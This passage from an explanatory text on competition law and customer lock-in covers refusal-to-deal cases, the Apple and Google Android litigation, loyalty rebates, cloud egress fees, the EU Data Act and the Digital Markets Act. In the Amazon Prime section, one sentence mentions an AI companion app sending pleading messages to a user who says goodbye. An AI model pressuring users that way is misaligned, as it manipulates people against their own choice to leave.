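Bard changed its biopsy gun so that rival needles no longer fitted. A software company can often keep rivals out without changing its product, because rivals cannot connect to it unless they know how it works.

Programs store data in file formats and exchange messages with other programs through interfaces. If a supplier keeps the rules for these secret, its rivals have to work them out before their own programs can read the files or answer the messages. Suppose a dental practice has 6,000 patient records in a format that only its current software can read. If retyping a record takes ten minutes, moving to another program takes 1,000 hours, and every new patient adds ten minutes. Courts are much slower to condemn a supplier for merely keeping its format secret than for a redesign like Bard's.

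### Why courts hesitate to order help

A court that finds obstruction can usually order the firm to stop. An order to help a rival is more complicated because someone has to decide what the firm must share, with whom, how soon and at what price. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the US Supreme Court doubted that judges could do this well. Verizon, a local telephone company, had a duty under telecommunications law to let rivals use its network, and a rival's customer complained that Verizon handled the rivals' orders badly. The Court declined to treat the alleged mishandling as an antitrust violation too.

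The Court had two further reasons, which Judge Neals (2025) quotes in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc*. Negotiations between competitors may lead to collusion, and forced sharing may discourage investment. Suppose a firm can spend €50 million on a new system that has an even chance of working. If a working system would earn €120 million when the firm keeps it to itself, the expected return is €60 million and the project is worthwhile. If a court would make the firm share the system, and it would then earn only €80 million, the expected return falls to €40 million and the firm will not build it. A rival that hopes for access may not build its own system either. The European Commission gives similar reasons for its own strict test, and also cites the firm's property rights and its freedom to choose its business partners.

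The investment argument depends on the price of access, since the project is still worthwhile if a rival pays enough. The argument is also weaker for file formats than for telephone networks. Inkwell wants to read Folio's format because 8 million people use it, not because it is fast, and Folio would have needed some format for its documents anyway.

### The Bronner test

The strict European test comes from Bronner, which the Court of Justice decided in 1998. The publisher of an Austrian newspaper wanted a larger rival to carry its paper on the rival's home-delivery network. The Court pointed out that newspapers can also reach readers by post and through shops. As the European Commission restates the test in its 2026 guidelines, a dominant firm's refusal distorts competition only if it meets two conditions:

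1. The thing withheld is indispensable. The company asking for it cannot realistically duplicate it or get an equivalent elsewhere, and needs it to enter the market or stay there viably. A substitute normally defeats the claim, even if it is worse.
2. The refusal is capable of eliminating all effective competition from that company. A marginal presence in a few niches does not count as effective competition.

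If the firm refuses to license intellectual property, such as a patent or copyright, the refusal is generally unlawful only if it also holds back technical development. It does so if the company seeking the license would have made something new that customers might want. The new product may compete with the dominant firm's own, but it must be more than a copy.

Inkwell would probably fail this test if it demanded the specification of Folio's new format, because it can work out the format itself in a year for €12 million, which is expensive but possible. Its claim would be much stronger if the work took three years and Folio changed the format every two years, because the Commission also considers how long duplication takes.

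The test applies only when a firm owns something it developed solely for its own use and refuses to share it. The Commission treats several similar situations differently.

| What the dominant firm does | Must access be indispensable? |
|---|---|
| Refuses to share something it developed only for itself | Yes |
| Develops something for others to use, then shuts one of them out | No |
| Cuts off an existing customer that competes with it and has placed ordinary orders | No |
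| Gives access, but on unfair terms or after long delays | No |
| Refuses access that a law or contract already obliges it to give | No |
| Dismantles infrastructure that a competitor relies on | No; the Commission may treat this as harmful by its very nature |

In every row except the first and last, the Commission applies its two general conditions, that the conduct departs from competition on the merits and that it is capable of excluding rivals. A rival that badly needs access will still find it easier to show that it could be excluded.

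### Microsoft's server protocols

The leading European case on technical interfaces concerned work group servers, the computers that let people in an office share files and printers. Microsoft dominated the market for PC operating systems and also sold server software. A server is of little use unless it works well with the office's PCs, so rival makers needed to know the protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange messages. According to Quimbee's *Microsoft Corp. v. Commission*, Microsoft had once shared this information with other developers but stopped after developing its own server software.

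The European Commission decided in 2004 that Microsoft had unlawfully withheld the information since October 1998. It fined the company €497 million, partly for a separate offence of tying its media player to Windows. The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld nearly all of the decision in September 2007.

The judges applied all three conditions, including the one for intellectual property, and found each satisfied, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Competitors' server software had to work with Windows, and Microsoft's refusal excluded effective competition and prevented a new product from appearing.

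These findings stretched the strict test. Some of Microsoft's rivals were still selling server software, so the information was not strictly indispensable to selling it. The judges instead asked whether rivals could compete viably, and did not think survival in a few niches was enough. A case note, *Case T-201/04*, raises questions about how the judges interpreted "indispensable" and "new product".

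*EU Court Holds the Antitrust Line Against Microsoft* reports that the remedy required Microsoft to disclose the specifications of its protocols to any company that wanted to develop competing server software. This was narrower than requiring it to disclose its program code, because a specification describes the messages that two computers exchange but not how either computer produces them. Rivals still had to write their own software, and Microsoft kept any advantage it had from writing better software. This partly answers the objection about investment.

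The order was hard to enforce, however. The judges had annulled the part of the decision that set up an independent trustee to monitor Microsoft, as van Rooijen (2007) notes in *Court of First Instance*. Microsoft did not offer the information on reasonable terms, and in 2008 the Commission imposed a further penalty of €899 million, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Court Rejects Microsoft's Antitrust Appeal, Lowers Fine Slightly*. The General Court later upheld the penalty but reduced it by €39 million. The Supreme Court's worry in Trinko was therefore reasonable, because even after the Commission had ordered disclosure, it took another penalty and another court case to settle a dispute over the terms.

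### Platforms developed for others

In 2018 Enel X launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays smartphone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, as SCL reports in *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025).

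On 25 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in Alphabet and Others, usually called Android Auto, that access need not be indispensable when a dominant firm has developed a platform for others to use as well. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse if access would have made an app more attractive to consumers. Google would have had a good defence under Bronner's indispensability test, because drivers could still open JuicePass on their phones and the app did not need Android Auto to survive.

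The reasons for protecting a private system are weaker here. Google had already decided that it gained from letting outside apps onto the screen, so adding another interfered less with its plans than having to open a closed system would have. Complying with the ruling may still take a good deal of work, because Google had no template for apps for charging electric cars and would have had to develop one. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) interprets the judgment as allowing authorities to make a dominant platform develop missing interoperability information in return for appropriate payment.

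Critics can fairly object that this penalises openness. A company that lets music apps onto its platform may later have to support charging apps, parking apps and many others, so it may prefer to keep its next platform closed and rely on Bronner. But a closed platform would lack the outside apps that attract users, which will often be reason enough to open it. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) points to another risk for platforms, that an authority may need only a cursory analysis of the effects on competition.

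Suppose Folio publishes an interface that lets outside developers write add-ons for its program, but refuses to let Inkwell use it. Inkwell could rely on the Android Auto judgment, because Folio built the interface for others. If Inkwell wanted the secret rules of Folio's file format, it would probably have to meet the Bronner test. So under European law a dominant firm may owe more to rivals if it has opened part of its product than if it has always kept everything closed. The Digital Markets Act partly corrects this by imposing interoperability duties on gatekeepers directly.

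### Security and technical impossibility

A dominant firm may have an objective justification for refusing to make its product work with another. If the justification is technical, the European Commission requires the firm to show that interoperability would compromise the integrity or security of its product, or that it is technically impossible. It is not enough that no solution exists yet or that one would be difficult to develop.

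The firm may take a reasonable time to do the work, depending on the technical difficulty, how quickly it can find the staff it needs, and outside constraints such as regulation. It may also charge a fair and proportionate fee that reflects the actual cost of development and gives it an appropriate benefit. If it ignores the request, that may count as evidence that it had no good reason to refuse.

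Security is the most serious of these defences, because every new connection gives attackers another possible way in, and users suffer if a court wrongly rejects a firm's warning. But the defence is also easy to abuse, so the Commission does not accept vague or general claims of danger. If Folio let its own add-ons use an interface but called it unsafe for other firms' add-ons, it would have to explain the difference. It might have a good reason, such as being able to inspect its own code and not Inkwell's, but it would then have to consider whether inspecting Inkwell's code would solve the problem.

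### The American rule

Enel X would probably have lost if it had sued Google in an American court. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that American firms are generally free to choose whom they deal with and on what terms. The main exception comes from Aspen Skiing (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell its own tickets to that owner even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because a jury could conclude that it had given up short-term benefits to weaken its smaller competitor.

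In Trinko the Court placed Aspen Skiing "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. Neals cites a later appeals ruling that allows such claims only between competitors that have dealt with each other before, and only if the monopolist appears willing to sacrifice short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. Microsoft's server rivals could have pointed to the years when it shared information with them, but they would also have had to show that it sacrificed profit by stopping. The supplier of the dental software would face little risk of liability even if it were a monopolist, because it never shared its format with anyone.

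This makes the American rule easy for firms to follow, and it protects investment well. But it gives a monopolist a reason never to begin cooperating, since only a firm that has cooperated can be held liable for stopping. It also leaves customers unprotected when a secret format locks them in, even if the format cost little to develop.

### United States v. Apple

A case against Apple concerns the limits of the American rule. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in March 2024, accusing Apple of monopolizing the US smartphone market and a narrower market for "performance" smartphones, which excludes the cheapest models. They allege that Apple restricted five technologies that would have made it easier to leave the iPhone. Neals describes the allegations in detail.

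| Technology | Alleged restriction | How it could keep users on the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Super apps, which contain many small programs | Apps must show the programs in a plain text list and may not sort them into categories | A super app works in much the same way on any phone |
| Cloud streaming, in which a remote computer runs a game | Developers must submit every game and update as a separate app | Users could play demanding games on a cheap phone |
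| Messaging | Other apps may not combine ordinary text messages with newer features | Users lose features when they message people without iPhones |
| Smartwatches | The Apple Watch needs an iPhone, and other watches work less well with one | An Apple Watch owner who changes phone also needs a new watch |
| Digital wallets | Only Apple's wallet can use the chip for tap-to-pay | Users cannot move a single wallet, with its cards and payment history, between brands |

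Apple asked Judge Neals to dismiss the case, and he refused on 30 June 2025. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Neals decided only that they would amount to a violation if proved. The plaintiffs put Apple's share of revenue at 65% for US smartphones and 70% for performance smartphones. Apple replied that they should have counted phones sold, and that Samsung and Google remain powerful competitors.

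Switching costs helped the plaintiffs show monopoly power. People who switch from an iPhone to Android may have to learn a new interface, move their data and buy new apps, subscriptions and accessories. The plaintiffs allege that nearly 90% of American iPhone owners replace their phone with another iPhone, but this is weak evidence of lock-in by itself, since many of these people may simply like their iPhones. The plaintiffs also allege that fewer than 10% of American smartphone buyers are choosing their first one, which may matter more. First-time buyers have no switching costs, but there are too few of them for a new competitor to grow much without winning over people who already own a smartphone.

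Neals also cited internal messages in finding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged an intent to monopolize. One Apple manager allegedly warned that super apps would make the iPhone less "sticky". In another message, an executive allegedly argued that putting Apple's messaging service on Android "will hurt us more than help us". The first message is more damaging because it concerns a restriction on other companies' products, while the second could equally come from a firm that only wants to keep a good product to itself.

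Apple's main legal argument was that it had only refused to deal, which Trinko generally allows. Mintz's *Judge Allows Justice Department's iPhone Monopolization Suit to Proceed* reports that Apple called the idea that it must open its technology on terms outsiders prefer "simply not a viable theory of antitrust law." Judge Neals rejected the argument because the plaintiffs accused Apple of imposing restrictions on developers and users, not of refusing to deal with rival smartphone makers. He compared these restrictions with the obstacles in the US Microsoft case.

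This distinction fits some of the allegations better than others. A rule against sorting small programs into categories restricts what developers may do with their own apps. But makers of other smartwatches and wallets are asking for access to functions that Apple built into its phone, which looks much more like a demand for help, and Apple competes with them in both products. If the case goes to trial, Apple may do better by contesting these allegations separately, although Neals said he would consider its conduct as a whole.

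Apple also argues that it should be free to design its products for security, privacy and a good user experience. Neals called this a factual dispute and left it for later. By the end of August 2026, Apple had won permission to seek records from 14 federal agencies, hoping to show that they chose iPhones for privacy, security or other features. PYMNTS explains that such records could support Apple's claim that some of the practices had genuine security reasons. They could also suggest that users stay because they value the product. But an agency may choose the iPhone for its security without needing every restriction. Apple can plausibly argue that it has to protect the payment chip, but it will find it much harder to explain how a plain text list improves security.

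Apple has since relaxed several of the disputed rules. In *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ over its iPhone antitrust case*, Constantin (2026) lists changes affecting small programs within apps, cloud streaming, the payment chip and messages to Android phones. According to MacRumors (2026), such changes have weakened the government's position. The changes also make Apple's earlier claims that the rules were necessary less convincing, unless Apple can show that it found a safe way to allow what it had previously forbidden.

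In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple and the Justice Department were in early settlement talks (*Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case*, Claims Journal, 2026). Apple had made several offers, and the department's antitrust chief wanted to resolve inherited cases quickly. It was unclear whether the states were taking part (*Apple reportedly seeking settlement over anti-trust case*, Inside Retail). Epic Games, which had lost most of its own case against Apple, feared a settlement that would not change how Apple runs its App Store.

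The 2025 timetable in the Apple case allowed for a trial in 2027, but the court had set no trial date by July 2026. In September the government and the states opposed Apple's request for more time to gather evidence, calling further delay an "acute concern", according to MLex's *Delays in Apple monopolization suit an 'acute concern,' US DOJ, states say* (2026). In late October the two sides were still disputing whether Apple must hand over documents from the past year, as AppleInsider reports in *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026).

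## Fees, contracts, defaults and obstacles to cancelling

A supplier can make leaving hard without changing its product or withholding information. It can withdraw discounts from customers who buy elsewhere, charge customers to move their data, put its own app where they will see it first, or make the cancel button hard to find. Courts have less reason to worry that restricting these practices would harm innovation than they did with Tyco's sensors. But customers like discounts and default settings, and many would be worse off if the law banned these outright.

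### Loyalty rebates

A loyalty rebate is a discount for buying enough from one supplier. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 electric motors a year. The dominant supplier's list price is €100, and each motor costs €60 to make. The factory must buy 800 from this supplier because its older machines take no other brand, but a rival could supply the other 200. The supplier offers 10% off all 1,000 motors if the factory buys them all from it.

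A factory that buys all 1,000 of its motors from the dominant supplier pays €90,000 after the loyalty rebate. If it buys 200 elsewhere, it loses the rebate and pays the supplier €80,000 for the other 800. To match the supplier's offer, a rival can therefore charge at most €10,000 for its 200 motors, or €50 each. If both companies' motors cost €60 to make, the rival loses €10 on each one, even though the dominant supplier makes €30 on each motor it sells at €90.

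In its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission calls the €50 the effective price and calculates it like this:

effective price = list price − (total rebate lost ÷ contestable units)

Contestable units are those the customer could realistically move to a rival. The fewer there are, the more the rival has to offer on each one to make up for the rebate the customer would lose.

| Motors a rival could supply | Rebate lost per motor | Most the rival can charge |
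|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €10 | €90 |
| 500 | €20 | €80 |
| 250 | €40 | €60 |
| 200 | €50 | €50 |
| 100 | €100 | €0 |

The rebate works so well because the factory is already locked in for most of its motors. A 10% discount on only the motors beyond the 800th would do much less damage, because the factory would lose just €2,000 by switching and the rival could match the offer at €90.

The Commission's presumption against exclusive dealing also covers rebates that depend on the customer buying all or most of what it needs from the dominant firm. In one older case, three quarters of the customer's needs was enough. It makes no difference if the customer asked for the arrangement. The firm can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that:

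- the arrangement covered too few customers, for too short a time, to exclude anyone;
- the customers would have bought the same amount anyway, because they knew when they signed that no rival could supply it;
- rivals could still compete for everything the customer bought;
- an equally efficient rival could have matched the rebate without selling below cost.

The motor supplier could not argue that rivals were free to compete for the whole order, because they could not compete for 800 of the motors. If a firm rebuts the presumption, the Commission can still win, but it has to prove from all the circumstances that the rebate could exclude rivals.

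The Commission makes no such presumption about other loyalty rebates, such as a discount for reaching a modest volume target. It usually compares the effective price with the firm's costs. The price counts against the firm if it is below what the firm would save by not making the units sold at that price, and clears the firm if it is above the full long-run cost of supplying them. If the price falls between these two levels, much depends on whether the firm planned to weaken its rivals.

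This comparison depends on the number of contestable units, which nobody can observe directly. In the motor example, the rival breaks even at 250 units. If the Commission's economists estimate 240, the effective price is about €58 and the supplier fails the test, but if the supplier's economists estimate 260, the price is about €62 and it passes. The Commission lost the rebate part of its case against the chip maker Intel in 2022, after the General Court found errors in its analysis, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. The difficulty of proving such cases helps explain why the Commission prefers a presumption.

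American courts do not presume that exclusive deals are harmful. A plaintiff generally has to show that the deals close off a substantial part of the market to rivals.

### Exit fees in cloud computing

Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage in their data centres. Many give a discount to customers who commit to spending a set amount over several years, much like a loyalty rebate. The *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that these agreements influence where customers run their programs, but that rivals can profitably compete against them. It therefore found no harm to competition from these agreements. The result would probably be the same in the motor example if the rival could supply well over 250 motors.

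The CMA was more concerned about egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, and Google was third with 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year.

To measure the effect of the fees, the CMA's *Appendix M* multiplies the amount of data each customer stored by the published price of moving it. For example, a company that stores 200,000 gigabytes would pay £12,000 to move it at 6p a gigabyte. If the company spends £200,000 a year on cloud services, that is 6% of one year's spending, or 2% of its spending over a typical three-year contract. The CMA could not simply add up what customers had paid, because low payments might mean either that the fees were small or that they were so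 high that nobody moved.

Spread over three years in this way, the fee averaged less than 5% of annual spending for customers of AWS, Microsoft and Google. It averaged less than 10% if they paid it all in one year. The percentages were higher than average for the smallest AWS and Microsoft customers. AWS and Microsoft objected that the calculation left out discounts and gave small customers as much weight as large ones. The CMA accepted that discounts would lower the figures, but pointed out that the percentage would be higher for data-heavy work, because it had divided the fees by each customer's total spending, including spending on work that involves little data.

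Fees of this size are unlikely to explain why 99 customers in 100 stay with their provider. The CMA described them as one barrier among several. Providers' services differ in their features and interfaces, and staff who know one cloud may not know another. Retraining engineers and rewriting programs probably worries a company more than a £12,000 bill. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, go further and call the abolition of egress fees "benignly unproductive". They want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products.

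Customers may also have received lower prices elsewhere in return for the fees. Providers publish the fees in advance, so competition for new customers could have pushed other prices down, as in Farrell and Klemperer's two-purchase model. But Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, which suggests that they did not pass all of the later profit on to customers.

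The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving both firms "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose a softer approach. *Actions on cloud and business software* (CMA, 2026) lists what the two firms offered instead. Both would waive egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch, even if they move only one service. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and AWS 90. Customers who use several clouds at once would pay no more than cost to move data between them. The firms would also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

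The board decided to open a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. Microsoft charged AWS and Google much more for some of its programs than it charged customers on its own cloud. A company that moved to a rival cloud could therefore pay more for the same Microsoft software.

On 16 October 2026, Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reported that the CMA still wanted AWS and Microsoft to do more about these barriers. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published the same day, proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. In November the CMA sent out a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how easily developers can switch clouds, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The European Commission said in June that both firms' cloud businesses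 should fall under the Digital Markets Act, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026).

### The EU Data Act

The European Union has gone further and passed a general law. The switching rules in its Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, cover cloud providers whether or not they are dominant, and even small ones. Providers must remove commercial, technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the procedure:

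1. The customer gives notice. The contract may not require more than two months.
2. The provider completes the move within 30 days. If that is technically unfeasible, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and may then take up to seven months. The customer can also extend this period once.
3. The customer has a further 30 days to retrieve data, or longer if the contract says so, and can then have it erased.

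Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a customer for switching, but no more than the switch directly costs the provider. After that date, it generally may not charge for switching, and the ban includes egress fees. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay to move data between them. The right to switch also covers customers that move to their own servers.

A provider's technical duties depend on what it sells. A provider that rents out only basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help customers get equivalent results from the new provider. Other providers must offer open interfaces free of charge and, where no common standard exists, export the data in a common, machine-readable format. No provider has to develop new technology or hand over trade secrets. Providers may still charge for moving customers off largely custom-built services.

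The Act has a larger gap, because a fixed-term contract may include a proportionate penalty for leaving early. Suppose the company with the £12,000 egress bill has two years left on its contract, at £200,000 a year. If the contract lets the provider collect a quarter of the remaining fees, the penalty is £100,000. Pinsent Masons advises providers to write contracts that secure as much of the agreed payment as possible when a customer leaves early. How much providers can collect will depend largely on what courts consider proportionate.

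Pinsent Masons considers the law premature because the EU never finished evaluating the voluntary switching codes it had earlier asked cloud providers to write. The Commission answered that few providers had adopted the codes. In November 2025 it proposed relaxing some of the rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. For contracts signed by 12 September 2025, the proposal would lift most switching duties from heavily customised services, other than basic infrastructure, and from small and mid-sized providers, but it would keep the ban on switching charges.

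### Defaults and user inertia

Anyone with an Android phone can download a rival search app for free in about a minute. Edlin and Harris considered the switching costs between search engines trivial for similar reasons. The EU courts have now rejected the idea that easy switching is enough to rule out a competition problem.

Google owns Android, which ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices in 2018. Manufacturers could use its basic code freely, but they needed a licence for the Play Store, where users download apps. To get one, they had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser and agree not to sell devices with unapproved versions of Android. Google also shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and mobile operators that did not pre-install a competing search service. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. The General Court annulled its finding on some of the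 revenue-sharing agreements and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Google Android*, 2026).

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) rejects Google's argument that people kept its apps because they liked them, and that the Commission should have proved that pre-installation was the real reason. The Commission first had to establish that pre-installation created a status quo bias, meaning that users tend to stay with whatever is already on the phone. Once it had done so, Google had to show, with more than its users' choices as evidence, that its apps were better and that this explained why so few people downloaded others.

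The Commission had evidence of the bias besides the lack of downloads, so its reasoning was not circular. In 2016, Google's app came pre-installed on Android devices, and people used Google for more than 95% of their searches on them. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, Google's share was less than 25%. People who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft more than most people did, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

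The judges also recognised that it may be impossible in practice to separate the effect of a bias from the effect of quality. Someone has to bear that uncertainty, and in this case Google did. This seems fair when the firm chose the default and has the best data on how people respond to it. It is less fair to a firm whose product really is the best, because its users would behave much as biased users do.

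Google also pointed out that manufacturers could install a competing search app next to its own, but the General Court had found this largely theoretical. Between 2011 and 2016, revenue-sharing agreements covered more than half of the Google Android devices sold in the European Economic Area, and each prohibited a rival search app. The Court of Justice accepted these agreements as context even though nobody had shown them to be unlawful. A contract that is lawful by itself can therefore help make another contract abusive.

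Google's other main argument was that the Commission had never shown that the pre-installation terms could exclude an equally efficient competitor. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to. Like the guidelines two months later, the Court did not require a comparison with an equally efficient competitor in markets with strong network effects and high barriers to entry. The comparison is also unnecessary for deciding whether a tie departs from competition on the merits, which depends on whether customers can get one product without the other.

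The General Court did examine whether the payments under the revenue-sharing agreements could exclude an equally efficient competitor, and it rejected the Commission's finding. So although the Commission won where it could rely on how people behave, it lost on the issue that required the same kind of arithmetic as loyalty rebates.

Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the judgment to make abuse easier to prove. They are probably right, but the Commission still has to produce specific evidence that a default could exclude rivals. In this case it had several years of data on usage and downloads, which it would not have for a default that a firm introduced last month.

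### Cancelling Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed shoppers up without their clear consent and then made it hard to leave. Joining took one or two clicks. According to the complaint, members cancelling online had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon simplified it shortly before the FTC sued.

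This was a consumer protection case, so the FTC did not have to prove that Amazon had market power or had harmed any competitor. The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. Under that law, anyone who sells subscriptions online, even a gym with one branch, must disclose the terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Three months later the FTC filed a separate monopolization case against Amazon, in which it must prove monopoly power.

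In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The trial began a few days later, and Amazon settled almost at once for $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The sum was made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling easy. Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether Iliad was simple enough.

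Even a small obstacle to cancelling can be very profitable. Suppose a million people try to cancel a $15-a-month subscription, and a confusing page makes one in ten of them give up for three months, although they could cancel in a few minutes if they persisted. The company earns an extra $4.5 million. Each of those customers loses $45, which is too little to sue over, but a public authority can consider their combined losses.

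The FTC had also written a broader "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The 2010 law remains in force, but it is easier to apply to menus and buttons than to conversational pressure, as when an AI companion app sends pleading messages to a user who says goodbye.

### What each rule requires as proof

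| Obstacle | Must the firm have market power? | What the authority has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity rebate, Article 102 | Yes, dominance | The exclusivity; the Commission presumes the harm unless the firm rebuts it |
| Other loyalty rebate, Article 102 | Yes, dominance | That the rebate could exclude rivals, usually by comparing prices with costs |
| Default, as in Google Android | Yes, dominance | The tie, and evidence that it could exclude rivals |
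| Cloud exit fee, UK market investigation | No finding against a particular firm is needed | That a feature of the market harms competition |
| Cloud exit fee, Data Act from January 2027 | No | That the provider charged it and no exception applies |
| Obstacle to cancelling, US consumer law | No | That customers had no simple way to stop the charges |

Rules that require less proof are much quicker to enforce. An association of Google's competitors complained about Android in March 2013, and the case ended more than thirteen years later. Parties disputing an exit fee under the Data Act may still argue about whether the charge is really a termination penalty, but nobody will have to define a market or estimate how many customers would have left.

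These rules also apply to firms that lack the power to trap a market. A cloud company with fifty customers will have to absorb the cost of every departure, and will probably recover it by charging everyone slightly more, so customers who stay will pay for those who leave. That is reasonable in exchange for the right to take one's data elsewhere, because a fee that only covers costs is hard to distinguish from one meant to deter customers from leaving. A similar ban on loyalty rebates would be much harder to defend, because many customers would simply lose a discount.

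## The Digital Markets Act's duties to let users leave

The Digital Markets Act came into force in November 2022, and its main duties have applied since March 2024. Google has to let Android users remove its apps and choose another search engine, whether or not anyone can prove that its defaults exclude rivals. When the Google Android case ended in July 2026, the Act already required much of what the Commission had sought in that case.

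### Duties without proof of harm

The Act covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers, messaging services, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company becomes a gatekeeper for a particular service if it meets three conditions, each normally decided by a numerical test.

| Condition | Numbers that normally establish it |
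|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion of yearly EU turnover for three years, or a market value of €75 billion, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

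A company above the thresholds can argue that it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission accepted this argument for Gmail and Outlook.com, according to *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds, but it has to prove all three conditions from other evidence. By April 2026 it had designated seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 23 services.

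After designating a company, the Commission has to show only that the company failed to carry out a duty on the list. It does not define a market or study the effects of the company's conduct. The company must be able to demonstrate that it complied. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for a repeated breach.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), written for the Act's first official review, explains this approach. Network effects, economies of scale and large stores of data can tip a digital market towards one company, and enforcement after the event could not on its own deal with that risk. ICLE adds that the Act's defenders thought Article 102 was too slow and uncertain, and wanted rules that were simple to apply.

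Enforcement under the Act has so far been faster than in Google Android, which took more than thirteen years. In March 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into the browser choices Apple offered users, and it closed the investigation in April 2025, after Apple redesigned them. The comparison somewhat overstates the Act's advantage, because Apple cooperated and Google went to court, but Apple also had much less to dispute under the Act.

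The drawback of a fixed list is that the Act does not cover whatever its drafters left out. Folio, for example, could drop its old file format without risk under the Act, because document software is not a core platform service and Folio has only 8 million users. The Act would not have helped Rijkswaterstaat either, because Broadcom is not a gatekeeper.

### Defaults, switching and data

Seven provisions bear most directly on leaving.

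| Provision | Services covered | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) | Operating systems, virtual assistants, browsers | Let users uninstall apps and change defaults |
| Article 6(6) | All designated services | Do not obstruct switching between apps and services on the platform |
| Article 6(7) | Mainly operating systems and virtual assistants | Give other companies the same technical access as the gatekeeper's own products |
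| Article 6(9) | All designated services | Let users take their data elsewhere |
| Article 6(13) | All designated services | Keep the conditions for ending the service proportionate |
| Article 7 | Messaging services | Exchange messages with other services on request |
| Article 13 | All designated services | Do not undermine the other duties by any means |

Under Article 6(3), a gatekeeper may refuse to let users uninstall an app only if the app is essential to the operating system or device and nobody else could supply it separately. In the American Microsoft case, the government had to show that leaving Internet Explorer out of Add/Remove Programs harmed competition, which Article 6(3) would not have required. The exception would hardly have applied, because Netscape was already supplying browsers separately.

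The gatekeeper must also let users easily change defaults that steer them to its own products. If the Commission has designated the gatekeeper's search engine, browser or virtual assistant, the gatekeeper must offer users a list of alternatives when they first use that product. Apple and Google now show lists of browsers and search engines in random order.

Article 6(6) protects switching between apps and services that people reach through the platform. For example, an iPhone owner must be free to replace one music subscription with another. According to the Act's preamble, pre-installing a product, improving it or cutting its price is not in itself a prohibited barrier. Lawmakers therefore dropped the case-by-case inquiry but roughly kept the distinction between an engineered switching cost and a better product.

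That duty does little to help someone who wants to leave the iPhone altogether. They must rely mainly on Article 6(9), which lets users transfer the data they provided or generated free of charge. They can also authorise another company to collect it continuously and in real time. Continuous access is more useful than a single copy because people can try a new service for a few months while keeping their data up to date in both. Meta, for instance, lets users schedule repeated transfers for up to three years.

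Under Article 6(13), gatekeepers must not set disproportionate conditions for ending a service, and must ensure that people can use those conditions without undue difficulty. The preamble adds that gatekeepers should not charge extra for closing an account or make it more complicated than opening one, a standard that a cancellation process like Amazon's Iliad would plainly fail.

### Connecting to rivals

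Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give makers of other services and devices free and effective interoperability with the same features its own products use. If an Apple Watch can show and answer notifications from an iPhone, another company's watch must be able to do so too. Under the Bronner test, the watchmaker would have had to prove that this access was indispensable, and even the Android Auto judgment did not rule out a fee.

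This duty makes new lock-in less likely. Someone who buys a rival watch to use with an iPhone can later change to an Android phone and keep the watch. The duty does much less for people who already own an Apple Watch, because Apple does not have to make its watch work with Android.

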